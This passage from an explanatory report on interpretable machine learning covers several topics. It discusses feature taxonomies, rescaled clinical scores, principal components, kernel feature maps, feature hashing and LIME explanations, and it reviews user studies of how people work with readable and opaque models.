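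Three of the properties mainly concern the people who build models. A predictive feature correlates with the target, which here is a car's speed. Horsepower does, and colour is assumed not to, although it would if the faster cars happened to come in similar colours. A model-compatible feature is one the model can accept without an error, which excludes colour, because a linear regression needs numbers. A model-ready feature is in the exact form used in training. Plain horsepower is compatible but not model-ready, because the model was trained on normalised values. If given a value of 150, it would run without an error but return a useless speed.

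Another three properties matter most to people who care about the car rather than the model. A readable feature uses words or codes that its users know, such as "cm" but not x12. A human-worded feature is phrased the way users would naturally put it. People can read "colour is blue: true", but they would say "colour: blue". An understandable feature refers to something real that users can reason about, which excludes normalised horsepower. The table also lists "colour is blue" as not understandable, which looks too strict, because everyone knows what it means for a car to be blue, even if the wording is clumsy.

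The last four can matter to anybody. A meaningful feature is one that users have reason to believe is related to the target. They know what a car's colour is but see no reason why it should affect the speed, so colour is understandable without being meaningful. A feature that looks relevant can also turn out to predict nothing. An abstract concept, such as quality, combines several measurements into an idea that users have a word for, usually with a formula that experts devised.

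A trackable feature has a clear link to the raw data behind it, including a warning if the value replaces a missing one, as when a lender fills in a missing month with an average. A simulatable feature also gives the user enough information to recompute it exactly. (Lipton uses "simulatability" for working through a whole model by hand, but here the term applies to a single input.) If the raw data are daily mileages, "total miles travelled per year" is simulatable, but "yearly miles travelled" is only trackable because it could mean a total, an average or a trend.

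Zytek and colleagues mention a feature called "test grade over time", which could be the slope of a student's grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average. These two definitions can give quite different values. For grades of 60, 80 and 70, the slope is 5 and the gap is 0.

They state three implications: every human-worded feature is readable, every model-ready feature is model-compatible, and every simulatable feature is trackable. The reverse implications fail, and the counterexamples are "colour is blue", plain horsepower and "yearly miles travelled", respectively. Otherwise the properties are fairly independent. In the table, x12 has every property that the model needs and none that a driver needs, while colour is close to the opposite.

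Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy is incomplete. They developed it from five of their own projects, mostly with tabular data, and it leaves out properties such as whether a feature is causal or whether people can act on it.

Still, it fits the distinction between explicit and known quite well. Simulatable features are explicit. Features that are both readable and understandable are close to known, although Zytek and colleagues don't require users to identify the referent correctly. Quality is then another case like the surveyor's rating. It has every property in the table, yet Zytek and colleagues classify it as neither trackable nor simulatable.

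A familiar feature name can hide what went into the feature. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises the predicted risk for black defendants. A malicious developer could fold race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", so that readers would no longer see its effect. MIT's lecture notes make a similar point about a single score for "neighbourhood quality". A familiar name can then do more harm than a code like x12, which at least prompts someone to ask what it means.

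### Familiar names on unfamiliar numbers

A feature with an accurate name and a published formula can also mislead, because people may know the name but not what its value means. For example, hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, and a simple model might use one yes/no feature for each group of related codes. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes or no with a graded score, so the features keep their clinical names but carry more information.

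Their method compares each of a patient's codes with one representative code per group, using lists of numbers learned from data to measure how similar the codes are. For each of the patient's codes it rescales the similarities so that the closest group gets 1 and the most distant group gets 0. A group's final score is the highest value that any of the codes gives it. With invented similarities for a patient who has one heart diagnosis and one lung diagnosis, the calculation looks like this:

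| | Heart group | Lung group | Kidney group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart diagnosis, similarity | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Heart diagnosis, rescaled | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lung diagnosis, similarity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lung diagnosis, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Final score | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

One patient has no kidney diagnosis but scores 0.67 for kidney disease. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that these scores need careful reading because they are neither probabilities nor measures of severity. Even a doctor who knows what kidney disease is could easily mistake 0.67 for a probability or a severity.

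Marconato and colleagues argue that people and machines can communicate only if things with the same name have the same meaning. They describe a game for transferring names from a person's ideas to a machine's numbers. The person gets a display of the numbers and a set of knobs, one for each idea they already have. If they can work out which number goes with which idea by turning the knobs, they can give the number that idea's name.

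Two conditions make this possible. While its own knob stays still, a number must not move, whatever happens to the other knobs. And as its own knob goes up, the number must on average always rise or always fall. Imagine a learned number in a credit model that goes from 0.7 to 0.2 to 0.9 as late payments go from zero to one to two. Even if it responds to nothing else, a person would struggle to recognise late payments in it. (Marconato and colleagues use the same framework to analyse concept leakage, where a named concept carries information about something else.)

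The kidney score fails the first condition if the variable the doctor adjusts is "has kidney disease". The score is 0 with only the heart diagnosis, and adding a lung diagnosis raises it to 0.67, although the kidneys haven't changed.

Standardised income, by contrast, meets both conditions. Marconato and colleagues count rescaling as harmless because it preserves the meaning, which is true of the feature's name but not of a value such as −0.5. To use a known feature, people need to know what its values mean as well as what it is called.

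### Known to whom

Whether a feature is known depends on the audience. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. Audiences also differ in whether they prefer summaries or the original data. MIT's *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, a news article about the taxonomy, reports that learning scientists would rather have a feature called "participation" than the number of posts a student made on discussion forums. Some of the doctors who worked with Zytek and colleagues wanted the original signal instead of a summary.

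Once the audience is fixed, researchers could ask its members what a feature refers to and check whether they answer correctly, so whether a feature space is explicit and known isn't arbitrary.

So far, researchers have mostly asked people whether they feel they understand a feature. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) found no existing measure of how well a user understands a given feature, so they built a questionnaire in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. Each of the 1,440 participants rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, including credit score and debt. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I know what this feature measures" on a scale from 1 to 5.

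The answers fell into two groups, one about what the feature is and how it is measured, and the other about whether it belongs in the prediction. A statistical model with both groups fitted the data far better than a model with only one group. The two groups were correlated at 0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categorical ones, so people who understand a feature tend to approve of it, but not always.

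It is debatable whether the second group measures understanding. A focus group participant suggested asking whether a feature is fair, citing postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example of a problem. Rossberg and colleagues left this out because it had nothing to do with understanding, yet the final questionnaire includes "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". Someone who knows exactly what a postcode is, and objects to its use for that reason, would therefore lower its understandability score.

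Another limit is that people can be wrong about what they understand. The applicant who confuses gross and take-home pay would rate "income" as fully understandable. In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected about 30 ratings per feature for two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers' health. The average ratings fell in a narrow range, from 3.52 to 4.52 for the telephone data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the health data. The researchers consider whether raters were overconfident or wanted to look good, or whether the features really were about equally easy to understand. "Hearing (right)" got a comparatively low rating despite its plain name, and they suspect its units were the reason.

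In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Páez argues that the requirement depends on what the audience wants to do. His subject is surrogates, which are simple models built to imitate a complicated one. He thinks the simplest surrogates help lay users only if their features "represent recognizable elements of the user's environment". One of his examples is a checklist that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Its two features are the defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court. If the features were unnamed, a judge would have no grounds for trusting or overriding the total.

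Unlike Guidotti and colleagues' definition, Páez's condition allows features that aren't atomic, and whether a feature meets it depends on the user's surroundings rather than on conventions in general. For Páez, how much understanding is enough depends on what the users need, such as knowing what they could change to get a different decision.

He takes understandable features for granted in his examples and admits that many systems lack them. A surrogate model with recognisable features doesn't show that the original model has any. Páez notes that the two models may not use exactly the same features, so a judge who understands every item on a surrogate checklist can still know nothing about the inputs of the model the checklist imitates.

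### Five tests for the loan score

Instead of asking whether a feature is interpretable, a lender could run five separate tests, each of them a task that a person either manages or doesn't. The formula and source data tests are about whether the feature is explicit. The name and referent tests are about whether it is known. Relevance to the target is a further matter. Here is how the named loan score would probably do if the lender has printed the formula for the score but not the code that calculates its two features:

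| Test | Developer | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: reads the label without a key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formula: gets the same value from the same records | Yes | Not without the rule for lateness | Not without the rule for lateness |
| Source data: can look up the records behind the value | Yes | Yes | Partly, from their own bank statements |
| Referent: sorts awkward cases correctly | Usually | Yes, with some training | Late payments mostly, income perhaps not |
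| Relevance: can say why the feature might bear on default | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developer's "usually" is deliberate, because someone can write correct code for a column without knowing how the branch staff fill it in, such as whether they record a payment on the day it arrives or at the end of the week. A loan officer may well know this.

Publishing the code would turn both failures on the formula test into passes, at least for people who can read code. It would help less for the applicant who misunderstands what "income" means and needs one sentence saying that the figure is take-home pay.

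Relevance needs its own row because a feature can pass the other four tests and still be objectionable. An example is X2 in the Taiwanese credit card file, which records the client's sex. Anyone with the key can tell what X2 refers to, and knowing this allows them to object to it.

If the feature names are removed from the loan score, the developer's column does not change. The officer and the applicant now fail the name, referent and relevance tests, unless they can work out the names from published code. If the score is built on Nubank's learned numbers, the developer fails the referent test too.

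## When opaque features can be translated back into known ones

A developer can sometimes turn features that fail these tests back into ones that pass, without changing the model's predictions. For example, multiplying a standardised income of −0.5 by 20 and adding 50 recovers the applicant's original income of 40. Zytek and colleagues think such reversals matter as much as the transformations that prepare data for a model. They would also merge one-hot columns back into a single category and square any value that the model uses as a square root.

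Recovering a feature's original values doesn't always give a readable rule. Suppose a score includes the term 0.5·√income. Squaring the feature gives back the income, but income has no single weight in this rule. A rise from 16 to 25 adds 0.5 to the score, and so does the larger rise from 25 to 36. Any transformation therefore needs two checks, because sometimes only one of these is possible: recovering the original values, and rewriting the rule in the original features so that people can follow it.

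### Principal components

Imagine a lender that records x1, an applicant's years in their current job, and x2, their years at their current address. It replaces them with two principal components:

z1 = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2

z2 = −0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2

(The method normally subtracts the averages first, which only adds a constant to what follows.) The lender's model is 2·z1 − z2. Neither component has an obvious name, but anyone can substitute the definitions:

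2·z1 − z2 = (1.2·x1 + 1.6·x2) + (0.8·x1 − 0.6·x2) = 2·x1 + x2

The score is twice the years in the job plus the years at the address. Someone with one year in the job and two at the address has components of 2.2 and 0.4, and scores 4 by either formula. The lender can also recover the original values, since x1 = 0.6·z1 − 0.8·z2 and x2 = 0.8·z1 + 0.6·z2. This works for any number of features as long as the lender keeps all the components, because the components only rotate the axes of the feature space, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum.

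The translation can be longer than the original. If z1 mixed 50 features, the one-term rule 5·z1 would become a rule with up to 50 weights.

Translation works less well for decision trees. A tree that tests whether z1 is above 5 is testing whether 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 is above 5. An applicant with three years in the job and four at the address is exactly on the line. The test is explicit and anyone can calculate it, but it is hard to say what it measures. Four more years in the job make up for three fewer at the address, and loan officers have no word for this trade-off. Because the two features are similar, a reader might loosely say the test measures "how settled the applicant is". Every test in the tree for California house prices in MIT's lecture notes mixes much less similar facts, and substituting the definitions would only make the tests longer.

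Now suppose the lender drops z2 and keeps only z1. An applicant with three years in the job and four at the address has a z1 of 5, and so does one with seven years in the job and one at the address, so the original values can't be recovered from z1. But the rule can still be written in terms of the original features. If the new model is 2·z1, it equals 1.2·x1 + 1.6·x2 exactly.

The ratio of 3 to 4 in that formula comes from principal component analysis, which set it from the variation in the features before anyone looked at who defaulted. Training set only the 2. The formula therefore does not show that a year at an address predicts default better than a year in a job, although it is easy to read it that way.

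The lender might instead publish 2·z1 − z2 but keep the definitions of z1 and z2 secret, as the publishers of some datasets do. Readers then can't even tell whether a long time in one job raises or lowers the score, because under other rotations the same rule would mean x1 + 2·x2 or −2·x1 + x2.

Such a secret may not last, because customers know their own records. Say one customer has the values 1 and 2 from before and scores 4, and another has a year in the job and has just moved house, giving values of 1 and 0, and scores 2. If they know the score is a weighted sum of these two values with no constant, together they can work out that the weights are 2 and 1 without knowing the rotation. With 50 features, it would take 50 customers with sufficiently different records.

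### Kernels that someone can write out

A kernel method never lists its features, but for some kernels a reader can. Take k(x, z) = (1 + x·z)², where x and z are now two applicants and x·z means x1·z1 + x2·z2. Multiplying out the square gives six terms, and each is the product of one feature of x and the same feature of z. The feature map is

φ(x) = (1, √2·x1, √2·x2, x1², x2², √2·x1·x2)

For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the kernel gives (1 + 3 + 2)² = 36. The long route gives the same number:

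| Feature | x = (1, 2) | z = (3, 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √2 × first input | √2 | 3√2 | 6 |
| √2 × second input | 2√2 | √2 | 4 |
| First input squared | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Second input squared | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| √2 × first × second | 2√2 | 3√2 | 12 |
| Sum | | | 36 |

This means that a whole model with this kernel can also be written out. Suppose training gave a weight of 1 to a past applicant at (3, 1) and a weight of −1 to one at (1, 1). Then

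f(x) = (1 + 3·x1 + x2)² − (1 + x1 + x2)² = 4·x1 + 8·x1² + 4·x1·x2

This version is a short formula in the original inputs and no longer involves the past applicants. For x = (1, 2), both versions give 20.

The list of features grows quickly with the number of inputs and the power. This kernel has 66 features with ten inputs and 5,151 with a hundred. Raising the power from 2 to 5 increases the count for a hundred inputs to about 97 million. Each feature is still an explicit product of named quantities, but a reader would gain little from the list.

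### The Gaussian kernel

The popular Gaussian kernel has no finite list. It measures similarity as exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. (σ sets how fast.) With one input and σ = 1, the kernel splits into exp(−x²/2) · exp(−z²/2) · exp(xz), and the last factor is the endless sum 1 + xz + x²z²/2 + x³z³/6 + … The features of x are therefore

exp(−x²/2) · (1, x, x²/√2, x³/√6, …)

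Anyone can calculate individual entries, such as the tenth or the thousandth, but can't complete the list or inspect all the weights. The space therefore isn't explicit by this report's definition, although it is closer to explicit than the phrase "never written out" suggests.

Roscher and colleagues still call a kernel model transparent, because it is a sum of kernel functions and training often has a unique solution. They are less sure about the choice of a Gaussian kernel, which designers can't always justify. They suggest that a distance measure suited to the subject would help.

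Though the feature space is infinite, the inputs are still the applicant's income and late payments, and Shapley values can divide a prediction between them. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, compute these values using the Gaussian kernel's structure as a product with one factor for each input. They remove an input by replacing its factor with 1.

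Suppose a model has a single past applicant, with weight 1, and a new applicant's similarity to that applicant is 0.5 on income and 0.8 on late payments. The prediction is the product, 0.4. With both inputs removed, it is 1. Adding income first changes the prediction by −0.5, and adding it second changes it by −0.4, so income's contribution is the average, −0.45. The same method gives −0.15 for late payments, and the two contributions add up to −0.6, the total change from 1 to 0.4.

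Computing these values directly takes a calculation for every subset of inputs. In timings by Mohammadi and colleagues, that approach handled at most 20 inputs in 20 seconds, while a shortcut they found handles 1,000. They remove an input by setting its Gaussian factor to 1, which means a perfect match. An applicant "without income" is therefore treated as having an income equal to that of every past applicant at once, which nobody has. The values are exact for this way of removing inputs, but another way would give different values that are just as exact.

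### Turning a kernel back into weights

Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, aim to replace the kernel model with one weight per original feature, as in an ordinary regression. They show that if there are at least as many features as training cases, and the table of features has full rank (no case's row is a weighted sum of the others), weights exist that reproduce the kernel's fitted values exactly. They also convert the penalty that kernel training puts on large coefficients, so the weighted sum solves an equivalent training problem.

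If there are fewer features than cases, the translation is approximate. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of training cases, and K̂ the closest table to K that the original features can produce. The "kernel accounted for" (KAF) is the sum of the squared entries of K̂ divided by the same sum for K. A KAF of 1 means nothing is lost on the training cases.

The exact result sounds like a discovery about kernels, but most of it follows from counting. Take two training cases, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and a model that multiplies the two inputs, so its predictions are 2 and 3. Two equations in two unknowns have a solution, here

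0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2

which gives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 for the first case and 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 for the second. The weighted sum matches a model that has nothing linear about it. It would have matched a neural network or a pair of random numbers just as easily, with different weights. On a new case such as (2, 3), the original model gives 6 and the weighted sum gives 3.4.

Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge this limit and show that the kernel's prediction for a new case isn't a weighted sum of that case's features, and that the approximation is imperfect for new cases even if the KAF is 1. A lender only needs predictions for new applicants, so the word "exactly" means very little in lending.

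The weights are also harder to interpret if features outnumber cases. Many different sets of weights then fit the training predictions equally well, and the penalty determines which set is used. A large weight may therefore reflect the penalty as much as the data.

Their first application predicts the sugar content of apples from light measurements at 256 wavelengths, which they convert into 255 log-ratios. The original file has 642 apples, but they use 179 so that features outnumber training cases. Over 100 random splits into 119 training apples and 60 test apples, the kernel and the weighted sum both had a median training error of 0.323. On the test apples, the kernel had an average rank of 1.38 and the weighted sum 1.62, so the kernel did better in about 62 of the 100 splits. The weights apply to log-ratios of light at numbered wavelengths. A food chemist may know what those refer to,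 but most people would understand neither the kernel's features nor the log-ratios they are translated into.

The second application is closer to a lender's situation, with far more cases than features. It predicts Crohn's disease from 48 groups of gut bacteria in 975 people, of whom 650 are in the training set each time. The median KAF was 0.749. These are the median shares of people whom each method misclassified:

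| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Weights that approximate the kernel | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The kernel had the lowest test error in all 100 splits. It beat logistic regression by 4.3 percentage points, and the readable version kept 0.6 points of that gain, or about a seventh. So a KAF of three quarters doesn't mean that the weights explain three quarters of what makes the kernel useful. The approximation's training errors are also almost the same as logistic regression's and far from the kernel's. Groenen and Greenacre report that its weights are a shrunken version of the regression's, though they vary much less from split to split. That stability is a benefit, but someone who reads these weights learns about a good linear model of Crohn's disease and little about the kernel model.

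### When features collide

The hash code for payments, which puts pharmacies and casinos in the same bucket, is a small version of a widely used technique called feature hashing. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2009) uses one hash function to assign every word to one of m columns and a second to give it a plus or minus sign. Each column holds the signed sum of its words' counts. If pharmacies have a plus and casinos a minus, a customer with four pharmacy payments and one casino payment gets a 3 in the shared column, as does a customer with ten pharmacy payments and seven casino payments.

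The signs are there to protect the comparisons between cases. Say two customers have p and p′ pharmacy payments and c and c′ casino payments. With signs s and t, the product of their values in the shared column is

(s·p + t·c)(s·p′ + t·c′) = p·p′ + c·c′ + s·t·(p·c′ + c·p′)

The first two terms are the correct answer. The last is an error caused by the collision. Since s·t is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the error averages to zero over random choices of signs. Weinberger and colleagues prove this in general and show that the typical error shrinks as m grows.

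Such averaging can't recover the number of casino payments, because the lender uses only one hash function and the two counts are already mixed. As with a dropped component, the rule can still be translated. If the column's weight is 0.1, each pharmacy payment adds 0.1 to the score and each casino payment subtracts 0.1. But the model was trained only on the mixed column, so the −0.1 isn't reliable evidence about gamblers.

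Recovering the words behind a column is also awkward. scikit-learn's *HashingVectorizer* has no way to turn column numbers back into names, which its manual page describes as a problem for people who want to see which features matter most. Someone with a list of candidate words could hash them all to find which ones fall in each column, but would never know that the list was complete. The manual page also says that collisions are rarely a problem in practice with enough columns, such as 262,144 for text.

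Hashing words into shared columns seems to do little harm to accuracy. Weinberger and colleagues trained a spam filter on 3.2 million emails from 433,167 users, containing 40 million different words. Cutting the table from 67 million columns to about 4 million made no visible difference to how much spam got through, although each column then held nearly ten words on average. They treat the larger table as equivalent to no hashing, though random hashing into 67 million columns would still leave about 45% of the words sharing a column. They then gave each user a personal copy of every word, creating about 16 trillion possible features, and hashed those into the same 4 million columns. The average user's uncaught spam fell by 30%.

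A model's features can therefore lose most of their meaning without any loss in accuracy, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

Models that hash their features can still keep the names of the important ones. In *MISSION*, Aghazadeh, Spring and colleagues (2018) object that hashing makes features uninterpretable. They train with a count-sketch, a data structure that uses little memory and lets them identify the useful features among billions. *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (2017) describes a related method that hashes most features but stores the ones with the largest weights under their own identifiers. This method consistently beat plain hashing on standard datasets, perhaps because those features no longer collided. Keeping the names didn't reduce accuracy in this case, so the unreadable design was unnecessary.

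### Explaining with different features

If nobody can translate a model's features, we can still explain a prediction with other features. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) do this with LIME, a method they designed for any classifier. They separate the model's features from what they call an interpretable representation, which people must be able to understand "regardless of the actual features used by the model". For text, this representation is a list of zeros and ones recording which words are present. For an image, it records which patches of similar neighbouring pixels are present.

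To explain why a model put an email in a certain class, LIME deletes random words from the email, runs the model on each shortened version and records the predictions. It then fits a small linear model that predicts those results from the words that remain, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The explanation is a list of a few words with their weights. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

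L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the original model f near this case, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity.

One example in the LIME paper is a Gaussian kernel classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, yet LIME exposed a problem with a short list of words. The classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers of the posts. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It's hard to imagine anyone finding this by studying the kernel's features. Understandable raw data were enough, because LIME could vary the words and measure how the output changed.

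Sometimes the substitute features also cannot express what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos as retro. No list of present and absent patches can explain this, since the tone belongs to the whole picture. They also warn that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is very nonlinear even near the case being explained, though users can measure how well the explanation fits the model there.

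### How the choice of representation changes the explanation

Someone also has to decide what it means for a patch to be absent. An image classifier needs a full image, so LIME fills the patch with its average colour. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, compared fill colours on a photo that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 84%. They divided the photo into 11 patches and covered all but one. The probability fell to 78% with average colours, 56% with a random colour for each patch, and 15% with black. The ten covered patches therefore seem to contribute 6, 28 or 69 percentage points, depending on the fill colour.

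Covering patches with their average colour works badly because a small patch is often nearly uniform already, so the covered photo looks like a blurred version of the original. In a larger experiment with between 5 and 40 patches per image, Sokol and Flach found that average colours hid less from the network than any other colouring, and that the gap grew with the number of patches. The other colourings hardly differed from one another, although Sokol and Flach caution that one of them can still fail on a particular picture, such as white on a snowy one.

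They use this to question a famous LIME example, in which a model told wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. Covering snow with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't seem to undermine this example, because a tool that fails to remove snow should understate how much the snow matters. It would be a better reason to doubt an explanation that left the background out.

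Tables of numbers are harder still. The usual approach divides each feature into ranges and records a 1 if a case is in the same range as the applicant being explained, and a 0 otherwise. If the applicant earns 40 and the range is 30 to 50, someone who earns 20 and someone who earns 60 both get a 0. The damage shows up even with the original loan score, which needs no translation at all. Suppose that everyone in the sample has two late payments and that those within the range average 40, so their average score is 0.3. A least-squares fit then gives "income between 30 and 50" a weight equal to 0.3 minus the average score of everyone else:

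| Everyone else in the sample | Their average score | Weight of "income between 30 and 50" |
|---|---|---|
| All earn 20 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Half earn 20, half earn 60 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All earn 60 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The same applicant could learn that their income lowers the risk, makes no difference or raises it, even though the model hasn't changed and every word in the explanation is familiar.

Sokol and Flach show more generally that, in a simplified version of LIME, the weights depend only on how the sample is spread over the ranges and on the average predictions there, so a lender could change the explanation by changing the sample. They recommend letting a decision tree choose the ranges, so that cases with similar predictions stay together. On Boston house price data, a tree with 80 regions separated high from low values better than a standard grid with 441. These tests used the true outcomes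 instead of a model's predictions. They also point out that tabular data may not need substitute features if people already understand the columns.

Text causes less trouble because a word can really be deleted. Nubank's transaction histories are more like text than a table in this respect. An explainer could delete every casino payment from a customer's history, run the network again and report the change in predicted risk. The customer would understand this explanation without knowing about the network's 1,024 numbers.

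## Studies of people using models with clear and unclear features

Only a study of people could show whether Nubank's customers would understand an explanation about deleted casino payments. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use models, mostly to test whether they can work through a rule or predict its output. Fewer have tested whether people notice when a model is wrong. Much of the evidence on unclear features comes instead from reports by developers who watched professionals struggle with them.

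### Calculating with inputs that mean nothing

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, came close to testing the anonymous loan score. They trained models on invented data and labelled the inputs only a to e, so that participants couldn't rely on subject knowledge. Each of 1,000 people recruited online worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, they calculated the yes-or-no answer for one case, then gave the answer after a change to one input. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort.

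For the logistic regression, people filled in a worksheet. In one version, they multiplied the five inputs by weights of 0.2, −0.09, −0.26, 0 and −0.21, summed the results and added 0.02. With invented values of 10, 20, 5, 3 and −10, the total is 2 − 1.8 − 1.3 + 0 + 2.1 + 0.02 = 1.02. They would then calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^−1.02), which is about 0.73, and answer yes because that is above 0.5.

These are the shares of people who answered correctly:

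| Model | Calculation | "What if" question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% on each question and 25% on both. Many people can therefore follow a rule without knowing what it is about. Because the inputs were equally meaningless in all three models, the differences between the rows come from the form of the model. The 54% for the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some people needed more than half an hour to run the network, although it had only three hidden units.

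More than a third of people got the logistic regression wrong, even with a worksheet and at most five inputs, though Slack and colleagues suspect that some never understood the task. Calling even quite small models simulatable by the general public looks optimistic.

Slack and colleagues justify their two tasks with the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct and to argue about how it would change if the client's details were slightly different. That argument would be difficult to make if the inputs were called a to e, because the lawyer couldn't say which fact about the client had to change, or whether it could.

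In their review, Zytek and colleagues found only one user study of features, by Yadav and colleagues. It covers the step before the one in Slack's study. In the loan score example, Yadav's participants would work out the 2 from the payment records, and Slack's would work out the 0.3 from the 2. Neither group would need to know that the 2 stood for late payments.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants knew what the features referred to, but not why they might be relevant. They worked through rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens. A rule might recommend spices, or vegetables with grains, for an alien who is calm, or who is nodding on a sunny day. The words are ordinary, and an on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains, but participants had no reason to expect nodding aliens to like grains.

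The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed 367, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right. Making the rules longer or more complicated had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did slow people down:

- An extra line in the set of rules added about one second.
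- An extra concept, meaning a combination of inputs that recurred in the rules, added about six seconds.
- Repeating the same input in more rules had no clear effect.

Surprisingly, people were faster when the rules spelled out a combination of features than when a separate line defined a name for it. The difference was about 13 seconds with medicines and 8 seconds with recipes.

This matters for engineered features, since a feature with a published formula is a named combination of other quantities. Defining new features to shorten a rule can make the rule slower to read. But the concepts in the experiment were new to everyone, and Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiar ones would behave differently. They cite a study by Ute Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes worked through programs faster when they recognised the intermediate concepts. For example, a borrower who already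 knows what a late payment is doesn't have to learn it from a definition.

### Readable inputs are not enough

In other experiments, all the inputs have plain meanings and only the model, or how it is presented, changes. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) ran the strictest of these in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*. Participants learned to classify vehicles approaching a checkpoint as civilian or hostile based on whether there were several people inside, whether the vehicle was slowing down, and whether there were other signs of a threat. Each participant got one of three versions of the rule, all of which classify every vehicle the same way.

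The shortest version is a tree that can stop after any question. A vehicle with several occupants counts as civilian at once. If the driver is alone and doesn't slow down, the vehicle counts as hostile. Otherwise the decision depends on the other signs. The second version is a complete tree that always goes through all three questions, so it has eight endings instead of four. The third is a table of the same eight cases. People learned the short tree much faster, made far fewer mistakes with it under time pressure and remembered it much better in a surprise test later.

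The experiment is nearly the opposite of hiding the names in the loan score, because it changes the form while keeping the features and predictions the same. It shows that form matters a great deal even when everybody understands the features, which is evidence against the view that transparency depends only on the choice of inputs.

A simple form doesn't always help, though. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two supposedly readable types of model with two black-box types, using data on Portuguese students at risk of failing and on house prices in King County in the United States. In one task, people saw the profile of a student or a house and had to predict how the model would classify it. In another, they saw the classification and had to name the feature that contributed most to it. With 160 observations per group, the researchers found no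 significant difference between the readable models and the black boxes, and if anything, people did best with the black boxes.

One reason was that people misread the readable models. Shown a diagram of a decision tree, they often named the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. For example, a lender's tree might first split applicants by whether they are over 18, then by whether they have made late payments. Nearly all applicants are over 18, so late payments determine most of the decisions. The participants had received detailed instructions, and the wording of the tree did not cause the mistake.

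Another reason may be that readable inputs make even a black box partly predictable. Someone who reads that a student has failed before and often misses class can guess what a reasonable model will predict without seeing inside it. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. That seems right for data about students and houses. It would be much less plausible if the features were named only a to e, because people wouldn't know what to expect from their values.

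The largest set of experiments tested whether people can use a readable model well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and number of bathrooms. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. On the main test cases, everybody saw the same predicted prices.

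In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, which fits the usual advice to keep models small and transparent. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people were more accurate with a model than without one, and would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

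A more troubling result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its mistakes less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and it didn't account for how unusual it is for an apartment to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. It therefore predicted far too high a price for an apartment the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

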